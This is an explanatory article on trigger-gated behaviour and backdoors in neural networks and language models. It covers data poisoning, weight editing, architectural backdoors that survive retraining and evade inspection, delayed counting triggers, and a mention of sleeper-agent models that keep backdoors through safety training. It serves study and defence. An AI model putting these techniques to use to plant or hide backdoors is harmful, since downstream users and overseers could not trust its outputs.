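# Trigger-gated behaviour in neural networks: how input tokens switch hidden modules on and off

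## What a trigger-gated behaviour is

A trigger-gated behaviour is something a neural network does only when a particular token, phrase or pattern appears in its input. On other inputs, the network works more or less as if the behaviour did not exist. Most of what researchers know about these behaviours comes from work on backdoors, which someone plants deliberately, either to attack a system or to study how an attack would work. Researchers therefore use terms from computer security, such as "attack" and "payload", even when the behaviour is harmless.

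The trigger-gated behaviour in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, is harmless. A Gaperon model continues English text in English unless the text ends in a certain sequence of three Latin words, in which case it continues in French. The developers planted this switch during training so that other researchers would have a public example to study. Godey and colleagues report in *Gaperon* (2025) that, on 1,000 documents the models had not seen, the switch to French worked in 91.2% of cases for the smallest model, 98.9% for the middle one and 99.3% for the largest. The training samples switch from English to French in the same way. In one that Lasnier and colleagues reproduce in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), an English sentence lists the kinds of organisation invited to a meeting, the trigger follows the word "foundations", and the list continues in French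 with schools and libraries.

A *backdoor* is a planted rule that makes a model behave in a chosen way when a trigger is present and normally otherwise. In Gaperon, the *trigger* is the Latin phrase and the *payload* is the French output. The *gate* is the computation in the model that detects the trigger and sets how strongly the hidden behaviour takes effect. The *gated module* is the set of neurons, layers or other components whose effect the gate switches on or off. A *clean input* is text without the trigger. A *near miss* is a clean input that resembles the trigger, such as a sentence with only two of the three Latin words.

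Triggers don't have to be text or be added to the input. In *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a particular person's voice, so a compromised speech recogniser misbehaves whenever that person talks. Definitions also vary in breadth. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify samples containing a trigger. This fits image classifiers well, but for a model that writes text, the payload can be any change in what it writes.

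### The parts of a language model

Current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words (the three Latin words make nine tokens). The model replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. This embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The middle-sized Gaperon model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*).

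Each layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information between positions. A head computes a weight for each position up to the current one, forms a weighted mix of the information held there, and adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's numbers, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a non-linear function. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the function's output.

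After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the final position into *logits*, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final position has access to the whole input. A trigger anywhere in the prompt can therefore change the next token only if its influence reaches the final position.

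The additions are what make gating easy to describe. A component that adds zero to the stream leaves everything downstream exactly as it was.

### The gate equation

The general form is

y = f(x) + g(x) m(x)

where x is the input, f is the ordinary network, m is the gated module and g is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. The output y can be the logits or the residual stream at some layer. With g(x) = 0 the output is f(x) exactly, however large m(x) may be. With g(x) = 1 the module takes full effect.

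Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, one English and one French, and the ordinary network gives them logits of 5 and 1. After softmax, English has a probability of 98.2%. Suppose also that the module contributes −4 to the English logit and +6 to the French one. When the gate is fully open, the logits are 1 and 7, and French has a probability of 99.8%. If the gate is slightly open on a clean input, at g = 0.05, the logits are 4.8 and 1.3, and English still has 97.1%. French becomes the preferred token only when g passes 0.4. A gate can therefore be well short of closed on clean inputs before anyone reading the output would notice.

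Two variants need only small changes. The trigger may switch a module *off*, which gives

y = f(x) + (1 − g(x)) m(x)

so that the module contributes on clean inputs and falls silent when the trigger appears. Or the module may *replace* the ordinary output:

y = (1 − g(x)) f(x) + g(x) m(x)

This can be rearranged as f(x) + g(x)(m(x) − f(x)), which is the original form with a module that cancels the ordinary answer and supplies its own. The speech backdoors of Krčo and colleagues include both kinds of payload. One replaces the transcript with a fixed phrase, and another appends text to the transcript.

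The replacement form goes back to the work of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) on image classifiers in *BadNets*. They imagined two copies of a handwritten-digit recogniser, one with correct labels and one with altered labels, and a third network that detects the trigger and selects which copy's answer to output. They described the ideal detector as a function that returns 1 for inputs with the trigger and 0 for all others. But their attacker had to return a network with the architecture the customer had specified, which left no room for a second copy or a detector. They therefore asked whether a single ordinary network with that architecture could learn to do the work of all three.

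Gu and colleagues trained a small digit recogniser on a mixture of normal images and images with a few bright pixels in one corner, which were labelled as the next digit up. The network gave the altered label for more than 99% of the triggered images, and some of its first-layer filters appeared to recognise only the bright pixels. Gu and colleagues also studied a larger traffic-sign network that misclassified signs with a sticker on them. They found no such filters in its early layers, but they reported that three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active if and only if the trigger was present.

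That "if and only if" looks slightly too strong. In a further experiment, they retrained the traffic-sign network on Swedish signs and amplified the signal into those neurons. At the highest setting, accuracy on triggered images fell from 61.6% to 30.8%, as they had predicted, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%. If the neurons had been inactive on clean images, amplifying their input signal should not have affected accuracy on those images. The simplest explanation is that g was small but not zero on clean images.

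Any altered network fits the equation trivially, because we can set g to 1 everywhere and let m be the difference between the altered network and the original. The equation is informative only if we can identify a quantity inside the network that is near zero on clean inputs and near one on triggered inputs, and show that the payload depends on it. For an added module, we can do this by reading the code. If the network learned its gate from data, its parts are not labelled, and f, g and m may share neurons.

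### Measuring a gate

The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The Gaperon percentages are success rates. A success rate alone cannot show that a gate exists, since a model that wrote French on every input would score 100%.

*Clean accuracy* is the model's ordinary performance on clean inputs, best compared with that of the same model before the change or of an honestly trained one. In the BadNets scenario it is also the customer's only check on the delivered network, which the customer tests on held-out data and accepts if accuracy is high enough. The backdoored digit network passes easily, with a clean error of 0.48% against 0.50% for the honest network. The traffic-sign network with a picture of a bomb as its trigger had an average clean accuracy of 87.1%, against 90.0% for the honest network. Gu and colleagues call these averages comparable,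 but accuracy on speed-limit signs alone fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a much larger drop than in the average.

*Leakage* is any effect of the gated module on clean inputs, and the leakage rate is the share of clean inputs on which the payload appears. Security papers usually call it the false-positive rate. It depends heavily on which clean inputs the testers choose. Krčo and colleagues put a backdoor into a three-billion-parameter audio model and measured a leakage rate of 3.8% on recordings of other speakers from the collection that supplied the target's voice. On FLEURS, a separate speech benchmark, the rate averaged 26% and varied widely between training runs. Near misses are the hardest clean inputs for most gates, so a test set without them may give a misleadingly low leakage rate.

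A model can have a leakage rate of zero and still perform worse on clean inputs. The same researchers altered Whisper-medium, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, and the payload never appeared on FLEURS, but the share of words the model got wrong there rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. Some of that increase may come from the extra training in general rather than the gate, and counting outputs cannot separate the two effects.

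A finer instrument for language models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model, p, and those of the altered model, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

The sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the toy case, the divergence is about 0.003 (using natural logarithms) when the gate is at 0.05 and about 5.8 when it is fully open. At 0.05, both models give the same token the highest probability, so a count of visible payloads would be zero, but the divergence is still above zero. Averaged over many clean inputs, KL divergence therefore detects leakage that the leakage rate misses. However, it requires the original model, and someone who downloads a suspect model often has no trustworthy copy to compare it with.

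### Three ways a gate gets in

A gate can enter a network through its architecture, its weights or its training data. In practice, these routes differ in the access they require.

Changing the *architecture* means adding or rewiring components, such as a detector and a switch beside the ordinary layers. This requires control over the model's design or training environment. NIST notes that this applies when a customer outsources training to a more powerful party, such as a cloud provider. Inspection can reveal the change, at least in principle, because the network no longer has the expected structure, which is why the attacker in *BadNets* could not use this method.

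Editing the *weights* changes the numbers in a network but not its structure. This requires a copy of the model and a way to get the changed copy to users, but not the original training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues showed this in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018) for an attacker with full access to a published network. They reconstructed stand-in training examples from the network itself and retrained part of it on them. Across five networks, for tasks from face recognition to driving, the change added 2.35% to the test error on average. The attack took minutes to hours, while the original training would have taken weeks or months.

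*Poisoning* the training data means adding examples that pair a trigger with a payload, so that ordinary training forms the gate. Here the attacker may never touch the model and only needs to place text or images where a developer will collect them, but cannot then control how or where the gate forms. The poisoned examples can be a very small fraction of the training data. The Gaperon developers used 25,600 samples for the French trigger among trillions of tokens of training text, and the models saw each sample once.

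Attack techniques and access routes do not correspond one to one. Liu and colleagues changed the weights by retraining on examples they made themselves, so their method resembles poisoning even though it requires access to the weights. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) proposed an attack that involves no retraining on poisoned data. A dishonest training contractor of the sort Gu and colleagues had in mind can poison the data, adjust the training settings and set individual weights by hand. Judging whether a backdoor is a realistic threat therefore requires knowing what access the attacker had.

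### History

Many of the techniques in this history are now out of date. Geigel (2013) presented a proof of concept for a neural network Trojan, in which the weights stored a malicious payload alongside the data for the intended task, and a specific input caused the system to interpret that stored data as the payload. The attack required modified code as well as a compromised dataset, which may be why NIST credits *BadNets* (2017) as the first backdoor poisoning attack. *Neural Trojans* (2017) examined the risk of buying ready-made networks from a vendor and tested three defences, one of which detected 99.8% of triggers with a 12.2% false-positive rate. Text was also an early target, as the 2018 attack by Liu and colleagues included a network that judges the attitude of sentences. Work on language models grew from about 2020 and came to include the "sleeper agents" of 2024, models with backdoors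 that persisted through safety training. Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), reported that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly the same as models and their training sets grow. One of their test cases was a trigger that switches a model from English to German.

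## How a network computes "if the trigger is present"

A neural network applies the same sums, products and simple non-linear functions to every input, so it can't handle a trigger with an if statement as ordinary software can. A gate is instead a calculation whose result stays at or near zero unless the trigger is present.

### A two-token condition

Many neurons use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose that a is 1 when the first token of a two-token trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, and that b does the same for the second token. A single neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes

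g = ReLU(a + b − 1)

With neither token, the sum is −1 and g is 0. With only one of them, the sum is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so g is still 0. With both tokens, g is 1. This is a logical AND, and it needs both the bias and the ReLU. Without the bias, one token would be enough to open the gate. Without the ReLU, an input with neither token would give g = −1, and the network would subtract the module's output instead of leaving it out.

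In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia language models for neurons that respond to particular features of text. They suggest this formula as a simple picture of how a neuron might recognise "Eiffel" followed by "Tower" and add the information that the text is about Paris.

### Noise and the choice of threshold

In a real model, a and b are rarely exactly 0 or 1. The neuron gets each from a weighted sum over the residual stream, which usually carries more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition. The directions that represent different features then overlap slightly, so a reading of one feature picks up traces of others.

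On a clean input that contains only the first token, a might be 0.9 and b 0.3. The gate then outputs 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, so the module acts at a fifth of its full strength. In the English–French example, that would lower the probability of English from 98.2% to 88.1%.

A higher threshold removes this leak:

g = ReLU(2(a + b − 1.5))

The factor of 2 only ensures that g still reaches 1 when both token readings are 1. The same clean input now gives 2 × (−0.3), which is negative, so g is 0 and the leak is gone. But if an input contains the trigger and both token readings are a weak 0.7, the new gate gives 2 × (−0.1) and stays shut, missing a trigger that would have opened the old gate to 0.4.

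In this case a threshold of 1.3 would separate the two inputs, whose sums are 1.2 and 1.4. A second neuron can also make the gate open fully just above the threshold and then level off. But if some near misses have higher sums than some real triggers, no threshold can separate all the near misses from all the triggers. Lowering the threshold then increases leakage, and raising it reduces the attack success rate. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same tradeoff between recall (the share of true cases caught) and precision (the share of detections that are true) for any classifier that uses neuron activations.

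The more tokens a neuron tests at once, the less noise it can reliably tolerate in the readings. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) work with features that a fixed weighted sum can recover with an error below ε on every input. For a two-token trigger, a near miss then has a sum below 1 + 2ε, and a real trigger has a sum above 2 − 2ε. If ε is at most 1/4, some threshold is guaranteed to separate them. The errors of 0.3 in the example are slightly too large for that guarantee. With n tokens the limit falls to 1/(2n), because the errors add up while the gap between n − 1 tokens and n tokens stays at 1. A nine-token trigger like the one in Gaperon would need errors of at most about 0.056 if one neuron tested all nine tokens at once. Testing pairs first and then combining the results relaxes that requirement, provided each stage reduces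 the error in its output before the next stage uses it.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a weaker condition, separability, is not enough. Two features may each be separable, meaning that some threshold always distinguishes present from absent, but by such a small margin that no MLP layer can make their AND separable. A classifier trained on a model's internal values may therefore detect a trigger's tokens in a layer where the model itself could not use them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise warns that decoding a feature does not establish that later layers use it.

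### OR, NOT and order

The same ingredients give the other logical conditions:

| a | b | a AND b: ReLU(a + b − 1) | a OR b: ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) | a AND NOT b: ReLU(a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

OR opens a gate when at least one of two triggers is present. It takes two neurons, because a + b alone would give 2 when both triggers appear, and the second neuron subtracts the excess. NOT alone is ReLU(1 − a), which is open by default and closes when the trigger appears, so it can gate a module that the trigger switches off. AND NOT can exclude a known near miss, for example by opening the gate for a word except in one context. AND, OR and NOT together can express any logical condition on a finite set of features, so a network with enough neurons and layers can too.

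None of these formulas depends on the order of the tokens, because a + b equals b + a. A gate that adds up "social is present" and "security is present" opens for both "social security" and "security social". To tell them apart, the neuron needs features that include position, such as "the previous token is *social*".

### Bringing a phrase to one position

At the position of "security", the residual stream starts with only the embedding of "security", so an attention head has to bring in the information about "social". A previous-token head attends mostly to the token just before the current one. It can copy that token's identity into the current position, along a different direction from the one that encodes the current token. The stream at "security" then contains two features, p for "the previous token is *social*" and c for "the current token is *security*", and a neuron in a later MLP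 can compute ReLU(p + c − 1).

The result is 1 for "social security". "National security" has only c and "social media" has only p, so both give 0. "Security social" has neither feature at its second word, so it also gives 0. Gurnee and colleagues describe this combination of a previous-token head and the current token's embedding as the natural way to detect "social security".

Heads that join tokens this way are common in ordinary models, which need them to reassemble words the tokeniser has split. In Llama2-7B, *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that the later tokens of a split word give extra attention to its earlier tokens in layers 1 and 2, but not in layers 3 to 17. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) identified early heads that specialise in this, and in four-token words the last token attended most strongly to the first. Attention patterns show only where information could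 travel, but *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) also tied heads to particular neurons. It found heads in GPT-2 that activate a neuron predicting "as" only in phrases such as "as early… as", and it checked the link by disabling components.

Attention also causes some of the noise described above. If a head places 70% of its weight on the right token, it copies that token's feature at about 0.7 of full strength, and the other 30% mixes in information from other tokens.

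An attention head can test for a pair of tokens without the neuron, since its weight depends on both the current token and the earlier one. With three tokens, the test starts to produce errors. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a set of reading notes, gives the example of a one-layer model without MLPs. A head that learns to promote "mind" after "keep… in" and "bay" after "keep… at" will also promote "bay" after "keep… in", because its contributions add together. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that MLP neurons can correct such errors.

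They also tested how well single neurons recognise phrases. For each of 21 compound terms, such as "prime factors", they compared 2,000 passages ending in the term with 8,000 near misses that ended with only one of its words in the same position. Many individual neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly, but on a wider sample of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in the smallest Pythia model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Testing on near misses is therefore not enough to show that a neuron responds only to the intended phrase. For "social security", summing the activations of three neurons separated the term almost perfectly from every other token combination observed, because each neuron had different false positives.

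A gate in a trained network may be a combination of neurons, each of which also takes part in other gates. Hänni and colleagues show that, with this kind of sharing, a network can approximate the AND of every pair of features using far fewer neurons than there are pairs, provided only a few features are active at once. With 1,000 features, using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons. In their design, each neuron instead sums a small random subset of the features with a bias of −1. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair gives a good approximation of that pair's AND. They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights is very likely to contain all these ANDs before any training. Both results are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as the numbers become large and do not give exact sizes for a real model.

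### Hard and soft gates

A hard gate has only two states, open and closed. The simplest hard gate is the step function, which is 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the network multiplies the module's output by that number (a mask), a closed gate sets the output to exactly zero. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) uses this form for a switch built from two mutually exclusive masks.

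The drawback appears in training. Gradient descent adjusts weights by following the slope of the error, and a step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so training gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. Trained networks mostly use soft gates, whose output changes smoothly. The classic one is the sigmoid,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

which runs from near 0 to near 1 and never reaches either. At z = −8 it is about 0.0003. Many current language models use a relative of it, the sigmoid linear unit, also called Swish:

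SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

At z = 8, SiLU gives 7.997, almost the same as the input. At z = −8 it gives about −0.0027, and at z = −2 it gives about −0.238. So a SiLU gate never closes completely for a finite negative input, and its output then has the opposite sign from when it is open. A module that adds to the French score when the gate is open will subtract a little from it when the gate is nearly closed.

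The size of the weights determines how nearly the gate closes. The output at z is larger than the output at −z by a factor of e^z, which is about 7 for z = 2 and about 3,000 for z = 8. Multiplying the gate's weights by four therefore turns a poor switch into a fairly good one. ReLU lies between the hard and soft forms because it closes completely below its threshold, like a mask, but opens gradually above it.

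### The gated MLP

Most current language models contain explicit gates in every layer. Older ones such as GPT-2 have MLP neurons that each compute one weighted sum. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced them with neurons that compute two and multiply the results. In the SwiGLU version, neuron n adds the following vector to the residual stream:

SiLU(w_gate · h) (w_up · h) w_down

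Here h is the residual stream at that position after normalisation, and each neuron has its own three weight vectors. The dot (·) means a weighted sum of the numbers in h.

- w_gate *detects*. Its weighted sum is large and positive when the stream contains what the neuron responds to, and SiLU turns that sum into the gate.
- w_up *scales*. Its weighted sum is an ordinary number, which sets how much the neuron contributes and can also reverse the sign.
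- w_down *writes*. It is a fixed direction, and the other two factors decide how much of it the neuron adds or subtracts.

In terms of the gate equation, g is the SiLU factor, up to a change of scale, and m is the rest.

A single neuron in the last layer can produce the English–French example. Suppose that w_gate · h is 8 when the trigger is present and −8 when it is absent, that w_up · h is 0.5 in both cases, and that one unit of w_down changes the English logit by −1 and the French logit by +1.5 (ignoring the final normalisation). With the trigger, the neuron contributes 7.997 × 0.5, or about 4 units, which changes the English and French logits by about −4 and +6, as before. On clean inputs it contributes about −0.0013 units, too little to notice. If the gate's sum on clean inputs were only −2, the neuron would contribute −0.12 units and lower the probability of French from 1.8% to about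 1.3%, so the leakage would be away from the payload.

The roles of w_gate and w_up are less distinct than their names suggest. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined 12 models and found that the two vectors are nearly perpendicular in most neurons, so these neurons read two different directions. In several cases both directions still represented the same concept, which they call double checking. In two dimensions, a neuron that uses the same vector for both activates on half of the plane. A neuron with two perpendicular vectors gives a positive output only in the quarter where both sums are positive, which is again an AND, but by multiplication. This is inexact because SiLU is soft, so two sums of −1 also give a positive output of about 0.27, compared with 0.73 for two sums of +1.

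Multiplication is useful here because Shazeer's layers have no biases, and so no built-in threshold. A part of the stream that hardly varies between inputs could serve as a threshold. Multiplying does not remove the trade-off, because a cut-off still has to fall between the noisy near miss from earlier (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) and the weak trigger (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

Shazeer introduced the design because it improved predictions. In models with the same number of parameters, SwiGLU reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU. He offered no explanation and credited the success to "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons are still poorly understood. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. Gemma models use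 a close variant with a different soft gate.

Every such model therefore contains a very large number of gates that nobody planted. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the language model OLMo-7B that promotes the token "well" when both of its reading vectors indicate that "well" is a likely continuation. In their sample, it responded most strongly to "Oh" in a sentence that continued with "well". This neuron has a recognisable condition and effect on the next token, but most neurons are probably harder to describe, since Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples for being easy to interpret.

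A hidden gate uses the same formula with different weights. Its w_gate responds to a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains, and its w_down promotes the payload. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) produced working backdoors by changing fewer than ten such neurons, without adding components to the model or changing its code.

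## Modules added to a network behind a switch

When someone adds a hidden module to a network as a separate part, anyone with access to the model's structure can identify the components that correspond to f, g and m in the gate equation.

### DeepPayload

DeepPayload, the attack built around two mutually exclusive masks, targets image classifiers that developers have already shipped inside phone apps. Li and colleagues added a second route from the input to the output, alongside the original network. On this route, a small trained network estimates the probability p that the trigger is in the picture. Ordinary numerical operations then turn p into a gate,

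g = sign(ReLU(p − 0.5))

which is 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The output is

y = (1 − g) f(x) + g t

where t is a fixed output chosen by the attacker. This is the replacement form of the gate equation with a constant in place of the module. In the running example, the original network tells cats from dogs and the trigger is a red alert icon. Suppose the network gives a picture a 90% probability of showing a cat, and t assigns 99% to "dog". If the detector gives p = 0.3, the output remains 90% cat. If p = 0.7, the output is 99% dog, whatever the original network computed.

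The step function would block training, so Li and colleagues trained the detector separately before connecting it to the switch. The trigger is a physical object that can appear anywhere in the camera's view and at any size, which makes it fairly hard to detect. The detector therefore takes its strongest response over all positions in the picture, at several scales. One good local match is enough, so this works as an OR over positions.

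Li and colleagues started with only five photos of each trigger object and pasted them into about 13,400 public images, varying the size, angle and brightness. They also made an equal number of images with unrelated pictures pasted in the same way. Without these, the detector might have learned to respond to any pasted object. The detector had 30,625 parameters, compared with 3.5 million in the smallest classifier they attacked.

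To test it, they asked 30 people to take 12 photos each, with and without home-made versions of three triggers:

| Trigger | Triggered photos detected | Detections that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter | 58.1% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

The attack success rate was 89.3% for the icon and much lower for the other two triggers. The 93.5% success rate in the abstract is the overall accuracy for the icon, which also counts clean photos that the detector correctly ignored.

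Because this is a hard gate, any leakage must come from false detections. Li and colleagues added the icon backdoor to five well-known classifiers and tested them on 2,000 images from the standard ImageNet collection. Accuracy fell by between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points. If false detections were equally common among images that the original network got right and wrong, the leakage rate was roughly 1.3% to 2%. The extra computation took less than 2 milliseconds per image.

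They also tried the attack on 116 Android apps and succeeded with 54. They counted an attack as successful if the app still ran normally with the altered model, which doesn't show that the trigger worked in each app. They illustrated the payload in three apps, including one that reads traffic signs. Of the 62 failures, 34 were in apps with protection against repackaging, such as a check of the app's own signature.

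### TrojanNet and subnet replacement

Tang and colleagues proposed TrojanNet, an attack that requires no retraining, in 2020. Its layout is similar to DeepPayload's, but its switch is different. A tiny added network checks a small patch of the image for particular pixel patterns and outputs zero if it finds none. A final layer combines this output with that of the original network. TrojanNet needs no separate mask because a module that outputs zero has no effect. Different patterns can lead to different labels, so one module can provide a trigger for every class. Tang and colleagues reported a 100% attack success rate, but this figure is not comparable with those for DeepPayload because an exact pixel pattern is much easier to recognise than a handwritten letter photographed by a stranger.

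The subnet replacement attack of Qi and colleagues (2022) overwrites a narrow chain of channels in the existing layers with a small trained detector, rather than adding components. It also isolates that chain from the rest of the network. A strong signal from the detector pushes the network's output towards the target class. The attacker has to know the architecture but not the values of the original weights. The altered network has the same layers and the same number of weights as before, so checking its structure does not reveal the attack. The network loses whatever the overwritten channels contributed, which matters less in a wide network than in a narrow one.

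In all three attacks, the detector consists of trained weights, so a user who kept the architecture but retrained every weight from scratch would erase it.

### Gates in the computation graph

A model's computation graph is the list of operations it performs and the connections between them. Training changes the weights used in those operations but normally doesn't change the graph. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues therefore built a detector entirely from fixed arithmetic, with no weights to retrain.

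They first modified AlexNet, an image classifier. An extra connection carries the original image past the convolutional layers to a pooling step near the end of the network. At that point, a fixed formula processes the pixels, and the network adds the result to its ordinary activations. The first version looked for a small block of white pixels. Pixel values v run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the formula

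(e^v − 1)^10

gives about 224 for a white pixel, 0.013 for a light grey one with v = 0.5, and 0 for mid-grey. The tenth power does the work of a threshold without any trained number. The detector then takes the minimum over each 3×3 region, so the result is large only if all nine pixels are white, which is an AND of nine conditions.

White patches are common in photographs, so this version could open by accident. The improved version computes one score for white pixels and another for black pixels, then multiplies the two scores. The product is large only for a region that contains both colours, such as a small checkerboard.

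The architecture's designer does not know what weights the user will end up with, so cannot choose which wrong answer the network gives. The detector therefore adds a very large signal as its payload, which overwhelms the later layers.

#### Survival after retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared this design with two backdoors stored in weights, one made by the BadNets method and the other by editing weights by hand. All three worked when the user ran the attacker's model unchanged. For the architectural backdoor, accuracy on a ten-class image set was 80.2% without the trigger and 10.0% with it, the same as random guessing. These are best cases, because the researchers trained 50 models for each attack and reported the most successful one that still classified clean images well.

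They then took a model trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data and the BadNets one faded slowly, but the architectural one remained. In the hardest test, they reset all the weights and trained on photos of 12 celebrities. Neither weight-based backdoor had any effect afterwards. With the architectural backdoor, the trigger still reduced accuracy to chance, and one model labelled every triggered photo as Will Smith. They repeated the training 50 times and found similar results on two other datasets, which is good evidence that their design survives retraining in small image classifiers.

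Bober-Irizar and colleagues say that an architectural backdoor needs a direct path from input to output without learnable parameters that could cancel it. In their AlexNet design, though, the detector's signal still passes through the last layers, which have learnable weights. The backdoor survives training because those layers could learn to counteract the signal only if they received it during training. As long as no training image opens the gate, the detector adds zero, so the backdoor doesn't affect the error and gradient descent doesn't adjust the weights to counteract it.

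Other results in the paper support this explanation. In some designs, the gate opened by accident during training, and the network learned a copy of the backdoor's function and subtracted it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also used an automated search to find backdoored architectures, but these backdoors had only small effects, and fine-tuning removed almost all of them within a few passes through the data. The only ones that survived responded to impossible inputs, such as negative pixel values, so their gates would have stayed shut throughout training. Building a backdoor into the architecture therefore does not by itself make it permanent. A user could presumably weaken even the checkerboard version by retraining on correctly labelled images that contain the trigger, although the paper does not test this.

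*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits Langford and colleagues (2024) with a more general method, which builds detectors from simple logical operations and provably survives any change to the weights. This guarantee requires a path with no trainable weights all the way to the output, because even one trainable weight on it could be set to zero. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this kind of backdoor also survived full retraining in experiments.

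#### Inspecting weights and inspecting graphs

Checking the weights, or comparing them with those of a reference model, cannot reveal a gate of this kind. The detector has no weights, and after retraining, every weight in the model comes from the user's own training run.

The graph must contain the detector, however, because the model can only perform operations in its graph. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from the input to the output. They also suggest calculating the range of values each component can produce and looking for components whose output always stays within the same constant bounds. Inspecting the graph would also reveal DeepPayload's bypass, and Li and colleagues recommend scanning for such structures. When they submitted their altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs many ordinary antivirus engines, none raised an alarm.

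People reading the code also struggled to spot backdoors. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 participants chose between clean and backdoored code for two models that process images and text. Eight preferred the backdoored version of the first model and ten preferred that of the second, citing reasons such as coding style and apparent extra features. After a warning that a backdoor might be present, one participant found it in the first model and nobody found it in the second. Several flagged harmless components instead.

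The study was small, and it tested people reading source files, not automated analysis of the graph. It is hard to say how well automated analysis would do. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* notes that no mainstream benchmark includes detailed labels for structural backdoors, and networks designed by automated search are already so irregular that an odd connection may not stand out.

### A gate that counts

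The gates so far depend only on the current input. Ding and colleagues added a stored count, O, of how many inputs with the trigger the model has received. The gate equation becomes

y = f(x) + g(x, O) m(x)

and the same input can produce different outputs at different times. Until the count reaches a threshold, the model ignores the trigger tokens and classifies the rest of the text normally. After that, each triggered input opens the gate, and the module adds 100 to the score of the target label and lowers the other scores. The original scores are usually between −10 and 10, so the target label always wins.

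Ding and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older language model, with four text classification datasets and a threshold of 500. Once the count passed the threshold, the attack success rate was between 98.7% and 100%. Clean accuracy was 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points lower than an honestly trained model's. The success rate stayed close to zero for roughly the first 400 exposures, so someone who tried the right trigger a hundred times on a fresh copy would probably have seen nothing unusual.

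The published formula does not match these results. The threshold count is supposed to be

(a/c)^(1/b) − 1, rounded up

where a, b and c are settings. With the values used in the paper's sensitivity tests (a = 250,000, b = 2, c = 500), this gives 22 exposures instead of 500. Setting c to 1 would give 499, so c may mean the desired count in the experiments and something else in the formula. The measured curves do show a delay, but the formula is not a reliable guide to how the tested code produced it.

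The paper proposes a delay so that everyday words could serve as triggers, because a backdoor that opened instantly on a common word would be obvious. The experiments used rare nonsense tokens, so they did not test this idea. In the basic design, reloading the model resets the count to zero. If a service restarts its models often or divides requests among many copies, the count might never reach the threshold.

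The counter is also a weakness for the attacker. A classifier like BERT normally stores no record of earlier inputs, so a stored value that changes whenever the model runs is unusual in its graph. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that careful manual inspection could expose it.

### Routers in mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models already contain switches between modules. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with several, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The router computes a score for every expert from the token's vector q, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The layer keeps the K experts with the highest probabilities and outputs

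MoE(q) = Σ α_i E_i(q)

where the sum runs over the selected experts, E_i(q) is the output of expert i, and α_i is its probability, often rescaled so that the selected ones add up to 1. This is top-K routing. Some models also have shared experts that process every token.

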